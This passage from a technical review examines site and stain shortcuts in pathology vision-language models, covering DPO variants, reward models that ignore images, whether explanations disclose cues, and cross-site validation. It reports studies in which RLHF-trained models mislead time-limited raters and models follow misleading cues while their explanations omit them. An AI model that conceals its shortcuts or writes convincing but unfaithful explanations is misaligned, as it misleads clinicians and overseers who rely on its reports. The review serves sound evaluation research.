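Slides from one site can also differ in ways unrelated to the finding. A hospital may change its stain supplier or its scanner. If most of its slides with necrosis date from before the change, the model can lower the loss by recognizing the older stain. Matching the slides by year and scanner as well as site would reduce this risk.

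Zhang, Zhou and colleagues did not test cases in which the stain, scanner or site changes while the finding stays the same. Their appendices cover the benchmark, the training procedure, a review by pathologists and a trial on photographs, but include no such test. PairSlide was more accurate than the published models on outside slides from CPTAC and BCNB, but the team did not report results for the supervised-only version on those slides, so Pair-DPO's contribution there is unknown.

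### Ordinary DPO in other multimodal models

Experiments outside pathology give a mixed picture of whether ordinary DPO improves a model's use of images.

In *Context Blindness in DPO*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on pairs in which the rejected answer mentioned objects that were not in the photo. Each photo came with a helpful caption. They then measured how much adding the caption to the photo increased the model's preference for the better answer. The increase was close to zero on 2,000 training examples with DPO and two of its variants.

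This result is weaker evidence about images than it may seem. Both conditions included the photo, and a model that reads the photo well would gain little from a caption. However, the team found that models whose preferences grew more with the caption also invented fewer objects.

Their remedy, context-calibrated DPO, adds two terms to the loss:

loss = (DPO loss with caption) − λ₁ · log σ(margin with caption − margin without) + λ₂ · (DPO loss without caption)

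The margin is the strength of the preference for the better answer, as in ordinary DPO. The middle term rewards a stronger preference when the caption is present. A model could satisfy it by weakening its preference when the caption is absent, which the last term is meant to prevent. The developers set both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, between 0.3 and 0.5.

*OMNIDPO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models that take video and sound. It combined ordinary preference pairs with comparisons of the same correct answer on clean and noisy inputs, rewarding the model for being more confident in that answer when the video or sound was clean. It used about 9,100 pairs from 1,076 videos.

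In *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmful requests that combine text and an image. Besides ordinary rejected answers, they used answers the model had written without seeing the image.

The table compares these methods with ordinary DPO. Lower numbers are better in the first three rows, and higher numbers in the others.

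| Study and model | Measure | Before | Ordinary DPO | Modified method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Responses with invented objects, Object HalBench | 52.7% | 27.4% | 4.8% |
| Same study, Qwen2-VL-2B | Responses with invented objects, Object HalBench | 16.1% | 6.0% | 1.6% |
| Same study, Qwen2-VL-2B | Hallucination score, AMBER | 35.5 | 39.9 | 16.1 |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Omni | Accuracy on video when sound is misleading | 74.1% | 71.7% | 84.4% |
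| Same study, MiniCPM-o-2.6 | Accuracy on video when sound is misleading | 74.7% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Li and colleagues, LLaVA | Safe responses | 61% | 82% | 89% |

Ordinary DPO helped in four of the six rows, in some cases substantially. It roughly halved the share of responses with invented objects in the LLaVA model, which would be hard to achieve through better wording alone. In the smaller Qwen model, it reduced invented objects on one benchmark but worsened the score on the other.

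The last column overstates how much the new losses help, because Ko and colleagues trained the ordinary DPO models in the table without captions. When they gave ordinary DPO the captions, the share of responses with invented objects fell to 5.9% for LLaVA and 2.5% for Qwen, so most of the improvement came from the data. They also tested a version that contrasts inputs with and without the photo instead of the caption, which is closer to the question of image use. For Qwen, this version also lowered the share to 1.6%, but its AMBER score was 18.2, slightly worse than the 17.5 for ordinary DPO with captions.

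The safety result is also only partly about images, since a model can become safer by reacting to suspicious wording. Li and colleagues illustrated this with ten unsafe requests that a model had handled correctly. They made the requests safe by replacing the images with harmless ones, and the pass rate fell by 50% because the model still treated requests as dangerous.

### Image contrasts on medical models

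Kim and colleagues allow a more direct comparison by testing nine forms of DPO on medical models. Five contrasted only answers, two only images, and two both. They trained each model on 10,000 examples and averaged accuracy over two sets of radiology questions and PathVQA. The table shows the gain over the starting model in percentage points.

| Training | What it contrasts | LLaVA-Med | HuatuoGPT-Vision |
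|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Best answer-only form for each model | Correct answer and invented errors | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Image noise | Original image and noisy copy | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Regional noise | Original image and copy with noise in the key region | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| mDPO | Answers, and original image and cropped copy | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| MMedPO | Answers, and original image and copy with regional noise | 1.4 | 2.7 |

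On both models, the best type of preference pair that contrasted only answers did at least as well as every type that contrasted images, so adding a damaged image does not reliably improve results. Adding noise only to the key region worked better than adding it to the whole image, perhaps because it removes the evidence and leaves the rest of the image intact.

Kim and colleagues also examined individual errors in image captions from LLaVA-Med. With one DPO model, severe misreadings of the image fell from more than 80% of outputs to 50%, but minor misreadings rose from 7.5% to about 30%. They conclude that DPO mostly made the errors less serious. They then built preference pairs around four common kinds of misreading by changing key words in the answer and finding similar images for which the original answer was wrong. Training on these pairs raised accuracy by 6.9 points over the starting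 model and by 3.6 points over the best of the nine forms.

In *HSCR*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise found that the source of the rejected answers matters. They removed 70% of the image information given to the language model and identified the words in its answer whose probabilities changed the most. They replaced these words with ones that depended less on the image, so the rejected answer differed from the correct one mainly where the image mattered. Training on only 2,000 examples raised accuracy on PathVQA's yes-or-no questions from 59.8% to 64.2%, while pairs written by GPT-4o raised it only to 60.4%.

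Training on the better data with ordinary DPO, which compares the correct answer with each rejected one, raised accuracy only to 60.1%. Most of the gain required an extra loss that also ranked the rejected answers by how wrong they were.

### Which contrasts can reward stain

An image contrast can reinforce a site shortcut if damaging the image removes the stain along with the tissue, because training then rewards the model for using either one.

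A blank image removes both the cells and the stain. Suppose a model learns to be more confident in "cancer" on a purple slide than on a blank one. If the slide does show cancer, this lowers the loss whether the model uses the cells or only the color. Heavy noise over the whole image may have a similar effect, depending on how much of the site signature survives in the encoder's features. The pairs of Li and colleagues have a related weakness, because the rejected answer is written without the image and cannot reflect the stain. A model can therefore learn to prefer the other answer by using the stain.

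Cropping a slide, adding noise to regions of it or removing selected tiles leaves most of the stain in place. Both versions of the slide so have roughly the same site signature, which largely cancels between them, but the model can learn to detect the damage.

Pairing two real images avoids the damage, but visual similarity alone is a poor way to choose the pairs. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* trained eight vision-language models on pairs of photographs with opposite answers to the same question. The score was the share of groups in which a model answered two questions correctly about both photos. Supervised training on these pairs raised the score by 5.1 to 10.0 points, and Pair-DPO added another 0.1 to 4.3. Pairing each photo with a similar one, whose correct answer was not necessarily different, did worse than supervised training on seven of the eight models.

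*Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) also uses two real images, each with its own report. The model learns to prefer each image's own report over the other one. To find the second image, the method searches the training set for a report that matches the facts in the rejected text. This search does not ensure that both images come from the same hospital, so the model may learn to tell them apart by hospital.

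Even with perfect matching, this approach would tend to preserve an existing site shortcut. Changing the model's general preference for one report lowers the loss on one image and raises it on the other. When the two images provide equally strong evidence, the loss is lowest if that preference is unchanged from the reference model.

Training a model with pairs that favor one kind of input can also make it worse at using another. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni using only the contrast between clean and noisy video, its accuracy in rejecting nonexistent sights and sounds fell from 90.5% to 66.0% on questions that combined video, sound and text. Adding the sound contrast and the ordinary pairs raised it to 94.5%. A pathology assistant trained to rely more on the slide may similarly start to neglect useful information in the question.

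A developer could target a site shortcut directly by pairing slides from different hospitals so that the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In the earlier example, one slide would show cancer with the screening clinic's pink stain, and the other would show benign tissue with the cancer center's purple stain. A model that relies on color would favor "cancer" for the benign slide, and it could lower the Pair-DPO loss by relying less on color. Random pairs from these two hospitals would instead reward the model for relying on color, because most of the cancers would be purple. As with other corrective pairs, the developer would have to stop training before the model learned to associate pink with cancer.

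## Whether better-rated answers and explanations conceal the shortcut

According to Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, alignment methods in pathology before Pair-DPO adjusted answers and rewards without contrasting one slide with another. Whether such training hides a site shortcut depends on what the judge rating the answers can notice and whether the assistant's explanation reveals the shortcut.

### What a rater can see

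In the earlier example of 200 slides, suppose the model follows the rule "purple means cancer" but supports every diagnosis with a textbook description. When it answers "cancer", it also describes irregular glands and enlarged, dark nuclei. A pathologist checking this description against the 90 purple slides that do show cancer will usually find it accurate, because most cancers look like that. The model's description of benign tissue will usually fit the 90 benign pink slides too. The pathologist could therefore approve both the diagnosis and the reasons on as many as 180 slides, although the color decided every answer.

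On the other 20 slides, the diagnosis is wrong, and a careful pathologist would say so, but each error looks like an ordinary misreading. Only someone who sorts the errors by hospital would see that every false alarm came from the cancer center and every missed cancer from the screening clinic. Raters who see one slide at a time, without the hospital's name, can't do this, so their ratings penalize the shortcut's mistakes without revealing the cause.

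### How pathologists rated PathChat

Lu and colleagues collected both preferences and correctness judgments for PathChat, so their study shows whether the two agree. PathChat had no preference alignment, so the study provides evidence about raters but not about the effects of alignment.

A pathologist picked one region from each of 52 TCGA slides and wrote five questions per case. PathChat and three other models answered all 260 questions. Seven pathologists ranked the answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Two pathologists also marked each answer as correct or incorrect, and after discussion they agreed on the marks for all four models' answers to 235 questions.

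Overall, preference and correctness pointed the same way. The median pathologist ranked PathChat above GPT-4V, the runner-up, on 56.5% of questions and below it on 22.3%. PathChat was correct on 78.7% of questions and GPT-4V on 52.3%. GPT-4V refused to answer 38 questions, but PathChat still led by about 21 points without them. The results differed by type of question:

| Type of question | PathChat correct | GPT-4V correct | PathChat ranked higher | GPT-4V ranked higher |
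|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the image | 73.3% | 22.8% | 70.6% | 13.8% |
| Diagnosis | 78.5% | 31.6% | 71.3% | 13.8% |
| Clinical background | 80.3% | 88.5% | 44.1% | 33.8% |
| Further tests to order | 80.3% | 89.5% | 44.8% | 35.6% |

On questions about clinical background and further tests, GPT-4V was correct more often than PathChat, yet the pathologists slightly preferred PathChat's answers. The differences in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.29 and 0.15), so this is only a hint that preference doesn't always match accuracy. Another hint is that the two weakest models, LLaVA-Med and LLaVA 1.5, were about equally accurate (30.6% and 29.8%), but the pathologists ranked PathChat above LLaVA-Med on 74.2% of questions and above LLaVA 1.5 on 67.7%.

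The ranking criteria may explain some of this. The paper's methods section lists them in order of importance as following the prompt, completeness, succinctness and accepted terminology. Only the first relates to correctness, and none covers whether the image contains the findings in the answer. The results section gives a different description of the criteria that includes correctness, so it is unclear how much weight the pathologists gave to correctness.

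Even the correctness ratings can't show whether the model relied on tissue or stain. Lu and colleagues kept TCGA out of PathChat's training data, which is somewhat reassuring because the model had no chance to learn which TCGA hospitals send which cancers. But that reassurance comes from the data split, not from anything the raters saw.

Training on ratings like these can make text-only models more convincing without making them more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models with human-feedback methods on reading questions and programming tasks. The models got no better at the tasks, but people with limited time to check accepted wrong answers more often than before, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. Those people could in principle have found the mistakes by rereading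 the passage or testing the code, whereas a pathologist has no comparable way to check whether a single correct answer relied on a stain shortcut.

### Reward models that ignore the image

Developers often replace human raters with a reward model, a network that learns from earlier preferences to score new answers. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, tested whether reward models for images use the image. They trained one vision-language model, InternVL2-8B, separately on three sets of preference pairs about general images. They tested each resulting reward model on new pairs from the same set, first with the images and then without them. The table shows how often each one picked the preferred answer.

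| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

Scores fell by only 2.8 points on average when the images were removed at test time, and by 1.2 points for a reward model that never had any images. The wording alone was therefore almost enough to identify the preferred answer.

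In POVID, for example, the rejected answers are good answers with invented details added, often ones irrelevant to the question. A reward model can learn to penalize irrelevant details without checking whether they are in the image. Length is another clue, though an unreliable one, since the preferred answer is longer in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs but only 31.5% of POVID pairs. The text-only models lost little accuracy when answer lengths in the test data were balanced, so they must also have learned subtler patterns.

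These patterns failed on other data. Reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on the set they had trained on and 68.1% on the other two. Within those other sets, they did 39.5 points worse on pairs that a text-only model got wrong than on pairs it got right. That gap probably overstates their reliance on text, because some of the pairs are likely to be mislabeled or hard for any judge. The practical harm was clearer when reward models were used to choose the best of 64 answers. Selection by the model trained on RLHF-V lowered the score on MM-Vet, a general benchmark, from 43.4 to 39.9.

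The team's remedy trains a text-only copy alongside the main reward model and weights each pair by

weight = (text-only loss) / (text-only loss + main loss)

If the text-only copy has a loss of 1.5 on a pair and the main model has a loss of 0.5, the weight is 0.75. If the text reveals the answer and the copy's loss is only 0.1, the weight drops to 0.17. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that can't be decided from the text alone. Accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the original data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%.

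None of these datasets concerns pathology, but the consequences for a site shortcut seem fairly clear. A reward model that ignores the image mostly rewards wording, and it can't reward stain directly or penalize a diagnosis based on it. An assistant trained on its scores could keep its shortcut and hide it behind better descriptions. The reweighting might not help, because a reward model that pays more attention to the image may learn to score by stain.

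Automatic ratings in pathology can have the same blind spot. *PathReasoner-R1* (2026) uses a language model to score a pathology model's reasoning from 1 to 5 on how well it matches an expert's reference text. The prompt includes no image, so a pathology model that reached its diagnosis from the stain and then wrote the expected findings would score well.

Choosing a reward model by its benchmark score may not solve the problem. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that a reward model's rank on preference benchmarks did not predict how useful it was for picking the best of several answers.

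### Whether explanations mention the cue

A model can describe a slide in detail without having received one, so its explanation might not disclose a shortcut that raters can't see. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models from 2025 about images without attaching them. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When the team asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose a nonexistent pathology slide, it named diseases more often than it called the tissue normal or gave no diagnosis. The team found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and those of real images.

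Lu and colleagues trained PathChat to point out when an image is missing. Such training doesn't guarantee that a model bases its descriptions on the images it does receive.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested explanations more directly by adding known cues. They wrote two versions of each question, one with a cue pointing to the right answer and one with the same cue pointing to the wrong answer. If a model was right on the first version and wrong on the second, the cue had changed its answer. They then used GPT-4.1 to classify whether the model's reasoning relied on the cue, dismissed it or did not mention it.

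Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning mentioned the cues far more often than other models, which almost never did. This is mildly encouraging for training with rewards, although the two groups differed in many other ways. Even the reasoning models mentioned written cues more often than visual ones.

The team also tested two associations that are more like a site shortcut because models learn them from their training data. Blond hair is more common among the women than the men in a set of celebrity photos, and water birds usually appear against water. When asked about a bird, the 12 models cited the background in 41% to 94% of the relevant explanations. When asked about hair color, 11 models never cited gender and one did so 1% of the time. Gender affected accuracy much less than background did, so some explanations may have been right to omit gender.

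Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models mention a cue when it would be reasonable to rely on. If so, stain is likely to go unmentioned. No pathologist would accept the slide's overall color as a reason to diagnose cancer, and a model that learned from pathologists' descriptions has probably seen few such explanations. The team did not run a controlled test in which the model learns the cue during training, which is how a site shortcut arises.

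### Mentioning a cue and still following it

An explanation that mentions the stain would not prove that the assistant had resisted it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colors of polygons and marked the image to suggest a wrong answer. They then added a written hint toward the same answer. The table covers 50 scenes for which the model had answered correctly without cues.

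| Misleading cue | Followed the cue | Followed it without mentioning any cue |
|---|---|---|
| Marks in the image | 44 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Marks and written hint | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

The explanations became much more open about the cues, but the answers became slightly worse. The model would have seemed to improve if only silent errors had been measured, meaning wrong answers whose explanations mention no cue. Of the 49 explanations for wrong answers with both cues, 35 mentioned only the written hint and only 8 mentioned the marks in the image. A pathology assistant could similarly cite the clinical history in the question without mentioning the stain.

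Asking the model to give its visual evidence and disclose any cues did not reliably help. On 40 polygon scenes, silent errors fell from 6 to 0, but the model still followed the cue 39 times. On recolored photos, the same request raised the error rate from 83.1% to 95.4%. Across 12 combinations of model and task, errors rose in seven, fell in three and stayed the same in two.

Newer commercial models gave mixed results. A small GPT-6 model followed the cues on 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity without ever mentioning the cues, but it didn't follow them on any of 48 recolored photos. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned a cue every time. These samples are small, and a mark that endorses an answer is a more obvious cue than a stain that tends to accompany a diagnosis.

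Another of the team's experiments suggests that the reasoning in an explanation may matter less than the answer it contains. The researchers gave the model 50 photo questions with misleading cues and supplied the beginning of its response. When they supplied the explanation it had written without the cues, it answered 30 correctly. When they supplied only its earlier answer, it got 38 right. When they supplied the explanation with the answer removed, it got 1 right. These edited explanations contained mostly generic statements, so a more specific description might have done better.

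### Explanations that a pathologist can check

Explanations can also help expose the shortcut, because they give a pathologist more to check. The label "cancer" can only be checked against the diagnosis, but "enlarged, dark nuclei" can be checked against the slide. On the 10 benign purple slides in the example, the model would describe abnormal nuclei that aren't there. A pathologist who noticed this would know that the diagnosis did not come from an accurate reading of the nuclei. The error would not identify stain as the cause, but it would be a reason to look for the cause.

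Some systems make such checks easier. In *Evidence-based diagnostic reasoning with multi-agent copilot for human pathology*, Chen, Weishaupt and colleagues (2025) present SlideSeek, which examines an average of 47 regions per slide and links its conclusions to findings at specific coordinates, so a pathologist can look at each location. In the team's accuracy test, one pathologist compared the diagnoses with the known answers. This comparison doesn't show whether the cited findings were present or had led to the diagnosis.

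*See, Measure, and Reason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked stated findings on a larger scale. Its benchmark, PathoVernier, has 759 questions about the number and density of cells, with reference counts from annotated images. A model must report its counts as well as an answer. A count passes if it is within 10% of the reference, or within one cell for small numbers. Among correct answers, 76% of the required counts from GPT-5.5 and 68% of those from Gemini-3.1-Pro failed this check. In one example, Gemini reported 12 lymphocytes where the reference had 7, and still reached the right conclusion.

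This supports the case for explanations, because the check exposed errors that accuracy scores did not show. But a wrong count does not prove that a model used a shortcut, since a person can often see which of two regions is more crowded without counting the cells correctly. The four medical and pathology models in the comparison, including Patho-R1, seldom gave counts complete enough for the team to check the resulting decision.

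The same study shows how the choice of reward affects an explanation's accuracy. The team started from one fine-tuned model and trained it further with different rewards:

| Reward | Correct answers | Correct counts | Answer agrees with stated counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before reward training) | 70% | 44% | 94% |
| Correct answer | 72% | 43% | 92% |
| Agreement with stated counts | 69% | 41% | 98% |
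| Correct answer and agreement | 75% | 47% | 99% |

Rewarding agreement alone made the explanations more coherent but the counts slightly less accurate. A rater who read the text without counting cells would probably have called this an improvement. Most of the changes are small enough to be due to chance, but they fit the concern that training can make explanations read better without making them more accurate. Rewarding both correctness and agreement gave the best results on all three measures, so the two goals need not conflict.

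Checking whether an explanation points to the right location faces a more basic problem, since current models are poor at finding the relevant tissue. *EviPathBench* (2026) asked models to choose the diagnostic region of a slide and measured how much their choice overlapped with the correct region, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). No model scored above 0.09, while always choosing the center of the larger surrounding region scored 0.25 to 0.28. The models did better at scoring regions that the software chose for them. A wrong location in an explanation may therefore reflect poor navigation rather than a shortcut.

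Pathology training can make a model more accurate without improving how well its attention matches the relevant part of the image. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* compared Patho-R1 with the general model it came from. Patho-R1 was 11.5 points more accurate on questions with images, but the overlap between its attention and the correct region was 3.7 points lower. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, and the comparison covers all of Patho-R1's training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward stage.

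### Concealment without intent

A shortcut can become hidden without any intent to deceive. An assistant that gets its diagnosis from the stain will still write about glands, because explanations of carcinoma in its training data usually do. Wen, Zhong and colleagues called the effect in their experiment unintended because the developers had asked for better answers, not misleading ones.

To find out whether alignment hides a stain shortcut, researchers would need to measure, before and after alignment, how often changing the stain changes the diagnosis and how often the explanation mentions stain in those cases. If the diagnosis changed as often as before but the explanations mentioned stain less often, alignment would have made the shortcut harder to see. If both rates stayed the same but pathologists rated the answers more highly, the shortcut would be just as visible in the text, but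 readers might be less inclined to look for it.

No study appears to have tested a pathology assistant's explanations against a known stain or site cue. *CPathOGen* (2026) comes close. It generates H&E images in which a researcher can adjust cell arrangement, nuclear shape or stain, and measures how a model's prediction changes. Its tests cover predictions of breast cancer subtype and survival, not written explanations.

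## Cross-site validation and data overlap

A site shortcut may reduce an assistant's accuracy at a new hospital even if the assistant's answers and explanations show no sign of it. Researchers can test for this without access to the model's features or reasoning, as long as they know which hospital each slide came from.

### Keeping each hospital in one fold

In cross-validation, researchers divide the patients into groups called folds. They train a model on all the folds but one, test it on the remaining fold, and repeat this until every fold has served as the test. The usual version mixes patients from all hospitals in each fold, so the model trains on slides with the test hospitals' stains. Howard and colleagues proposed preserved-site cross-validation, which puts all of a hospital's patients in the same fold.

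Assigning whole hospitals at random could leave most patients with a given mutation in one fold. The team instead looks for the assignment that minimizes

error = Σ_f Σ_c [ Σ_s m(s,c) · n(s,f) − N(f)/k ]²

Here m(s,c) is 1 if hospital s goes into fold c and 0 if it doesn't, and each hospital must go into exactly one fold. Hospital s has n(s,f) patients with outcome f, N(f) is the total number of such patients across all hospitals, and k is the number of folds. The bracket measures how far a fold is from its equal share of an outcome.

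A small example with invented numbers and two folds shows how this works:

| Hospital | Patients with the mutation | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 30 |
| D | 0 | 30 |

An equal split puts 30 patients with the mutation and 50 without in each fold. Putting A with D and B with C achieves this, so the error is 0. Putting A with B and C with D gives one fold 50 patients with the mutation and the other 10, and the error is 20² + 20² + 10² + 10² = 1,000.

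Howard and colleagues used three folds for 58 outcomes in six TCGA cancers. For 32 outcomes, the folds were as well balanced as in ordinary cross-validation. For seven outcomes, at least one fold was more than ten patients away from balance for some group. All seven were in colorectal cancer, for which fewer hospitals had contributed slides.

### Which predictions lost accuracy

The team trained networks to predict each outcome with both kinds of folds. Keeping hospitals apart lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 outcomes that the networks could predict with mixed folds, 51 had a lower AUROC when hospitals were kept apart, and 20 could no longer be predicted better than chance. The table shows some of the larger drops.

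| Prediction | Cancer | Hospitals mixed | Hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Squamous cell lung | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| ALK gene fusion | Squamous cell lung | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| RNF43 mutation | Colorectal | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| Three years without progression | Squamous cell lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
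| Mucinous tumor type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

An AUROC well below 0.5, such as 0.404, means the network tended to rank patients in the wrong order. This could happen if the link between stain and outcome at the training hospitals was reversed at the test hospitals. It could also be chance, since some of these mutations are rare.

Accuracy fell much less for features that pathologists can see. It did not change for tumor grade in head and neck cancer, and it fell only slightly for distinguishing ductal from lobular breast cancer. Predictions of HER2 status, estrogen receptor status and TP53 mutations in breast cancer also lost little or no accuracy, although all three vary between hospitals. A model may therefore gain little from differences between hospitals if the tissue already provides good evidence.

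These networks date from 2021, but the problem persists in newer encoders. In *Beyond Diagnostic Performance*, classifiers built on recent pathology encoders also lost accuracy on systematically different test data. Accuracy fell even for subtypes of lung and kidney cancer, which pathologists can usually tell apart under the microscope.

### Ancestry and the hospital

The largest drop in the study, 0.291, was for genetic ancestry in breast cancer. Hospitals serve different populations, so a network that recognizes the hospital can often predict a patient's ancestry. Once the team separated the hospitals, the network did no better than chance.

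The team looked more closely at the University of Chicago, the only hospital in the breast cancer data where most patients had African ancestry. If a network had linked that hospital's stain to African ancestry, it would tend to misclassify the hospital's patients of European ancestry. These errors were more common when the network had trained on other slides from the same hospital. The result is a useful illustration but weak evidence on its own, because the statistical test counted 2,206 tiles as separate observations when they came from only 20 patients, three of whom had European ancestry.

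The same mechanism could affect a model's prognosis for a patient. UChicago Medicine's *Artificial intelligence models to analyze cancer images can take shortcuts* gives the example of a hospital whose patients do worse because they have less access to care. A model could learn to predict a poor outcome from that hospital's stain, regardless of what the patient's tumor looks like.

### Overlap in the data for assistants

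Pathology assistants seldom face a test like this. Zhang, Kang and colleagues compared eight datasets used to train assistants with four sets of test questions, all four based on TCGA slides. They calculated two kinds of overlap:

- Patient overlap is the share of test patients who also have a slide in the training data.
- Site overlap is the share of test sites that also contributed slides to the training data.

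Site overlap is measured by the number of sites rather than slides, so an overlap of 11% could involve far more than 11% of the test slides if the shared sites contributed many of them.

The training set of WSI-Bench includes 92.3% of the patients in SlideBench's TCGA questions and 100% of the test patients in WSI-VQA, a smaller benchmark. It also includes 83.1% of the patients in WSI-Bench's own test set, partly because the official split is by slide, according to *Look Beyond the Question* (2026), so slides from one patient can appear in both sets. That study split the data by patient when choosing a version of its model, but still reported its main results on the official test set.

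Keeping patients apart does not keep hospitals apart, as these comparisons show:

| Training data | Test data | Patient overlap | Site overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSI-VQA | WSI-VQA | 0% | 100% |
| SlideInstruction++ | SlideBench, TCGA questions | 0% | 85.5% |
| SlideInstruction++ | WSI-VQA | 66.3% | 94.7% |
| SlideInstruction+ | SlideBench, TCGA questions | 0% | 11.0% |
| SlideInstruction+ | WSI-Bench | 0% | 11.3% |

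WSI-VQA covers 977 breast cancer slides, 86 of them in the test set. Its split separates patients correctly, but every test site also supplied training slides, so a model could use a site shortcut throughout the test without losing accuracy. *CTIS-QA* (2026) reuses this patient split for a newer benchmark, which should have the same problem.

The audit covers only the stage where an assistant learns from questions and answers. Preference pairs need the same check, because pairs from a test hospital can teach the model which diagnoses are common there. Encoder pretraining may also have included slides from the test hospitals, but that seems less likely to create a shortcut by itself unless the encoder learned from text too, as CONCH did.

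### The gap between seen and unseen patients

If a test patient was in the training data, a model may reproduce that patient's memorized report instead of basing its report on the slide. The features contain enough information to make this possible. Zhang, Kang and colleagues trained a linear probe to match slides to patients who had several slides. Its accuracy was 14.0% with CONCH features and 20.3% with TITAN features, compared with about 0.3% by chance.

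Individual slides are recognizable too. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, probes identified which prostate slide a tile came from 81% to 90% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Classifiers were 20 to 27 percentage points less accurate on new slides than on other tiles from slides they had trained on. Some of that difference is expected, because tiles from the same slide often show the same tumor.

Zhang, Kang and colleagues argue that overlap inflates published scores. In their comparison on SlideBench's TCGA questions, the two most accurate models, MLLM-HWSI (89.6%) and WSI-LLaVA (82.5%), were trained on data from 92.3% of the test patients. But SlideChat scored 81.2% with no patient overlap, and PathGen-LLaVA scored only 46.5% with 94.3% overlap. Patient overlap therefore can't explain most of the differences between these models. SlideChat may have had a different advantage, since *Navigating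 Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models* notes that the same pipeline produced both its training questions and SlideBench's questions.

For a more direct test, the team ran WSI-LLaVA on SlideBench and compared its results on questions about patients in its training data with its results on questions about other patients. The first three columns of numbers in the table are from the audit. The last is a 95% margin of error, calculated from those three with the standard formula for the difference between two proportions.

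| Questions | Seen patients | Unseen patients | Gap, in points | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy | 71.8% of 78 | 64.3% of 14 | 7.5 | ±27 |
| Endometrial cancer | 67.4% of 190 | 61.1% of 36 | 6.3 | ±17 |
| Endometrial and colon cancer | 65.9% of 325 | 62.1% of 58 | 3.8 | ±14 |
| Diagnosis | 64.8% of 233 | 61.4% of 44 | 3.4 | ±16 |

Every margin of error is much larger than the gap. For microscopy questions, the result is compatible with scores on seen patients being anywhere from 19 points lower to 34 points higher. The true margins are probably wider, because the formula treats questions as independent even though several can concern the same patient.

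Zhang, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the gap is uncertain but consider its direction reliable because it is the same in four subsets that they treat as independent. The subsets are not independent, because the endometrial questions are part of the endometrial and colon pool. The microscopy and diagnosis questions about unseen patients together also have the same totals as that pool (58 questions, 36 correct answers), so the table appears to divide one set of questions in two ways.

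Subtracting the endometrial questions from the pool leaves the colon cancer questions, of which WSI-LLaVA answered about 86 of 135 correctly for seen patients and 14 of 22 for unseen ones, both 64%. The overall gap therefore comes entirely from endometrial cancer. Memorization may well inflate the scores, but these data do not establish that it does.

Even a well-established gap could arise because the model memorized patients' reports, without using a hospital's stain to diagnose other patients. To isolate the effect of the site, researchers would have to compare the model's performance on new patients from hospitals in the training data with its performance on new patients from other hospitals.

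### Reading a drop at new hospitals

A drop in that comparison could come from a shortcut that no longer works, but it could also have other causes. A model may perform worse on tissue with an unfamiliar stain even if it never used stain to predict a diagnosis. Patients at the new hospitals may also have tumors that are harder to classify. Howard and colleagues warn that their method can hide a real biological association that occurs at only one hospital.

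Differences between patients can also raise accuracy. *Prediction of homologous recombination deficiency from routine histology* describes models trained on TCGA to detect a defect in DNA repair. Most did better on CPTAC than in cross-validation on TCGA. For pancreatic cancer, the AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.81, although both figures were very uncertain. If the outside patients are easier to classify, this can mask the accuracy a model loses when a shortcut fails.

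A model's performance can fall to chance even when the tissue contains useful signal. Howard and colleagues could not predict RNF43 mutations in colorectal cancer once they separated the hospitals. But Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, reached an AUROC of 0.86 for the same mutation on two patient groups outside their training data, and 0.80 on TCGA. They used a newer encoder and trained on 731 patients from three other studies.

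Even when the patients are well matched, a smaller drop in accuracy at new hospitals after alignment doesn't mean that alignment weakened the shortcut, though it is good news for patients there. In the earlier calculation with three sets of preference pairs, the first set doubled the model's site weight. Accuracy still rose from 50% to 69% on slides where the site pointed to the wrong answer, and from 94% to almost 100% on slides where the site and the tissue agreed. The gap between the two kinds of slides therefore shrank from 44 points to 31, even though the model relied more on the site.

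A model that ignores the slide may show no drop in accuracy between hospitals. LLaVA-Med answered 33% of the harder CleanSlide questions correctly and 35% of those about BCNB slides, which could be mistaken for stable performance across hospitals, but it also scored 35% on BCNB with a blank image. If the drop shrinks after alignment, researchers therefore also need the blank-image score to check that the model hasn't stopped using the slide.

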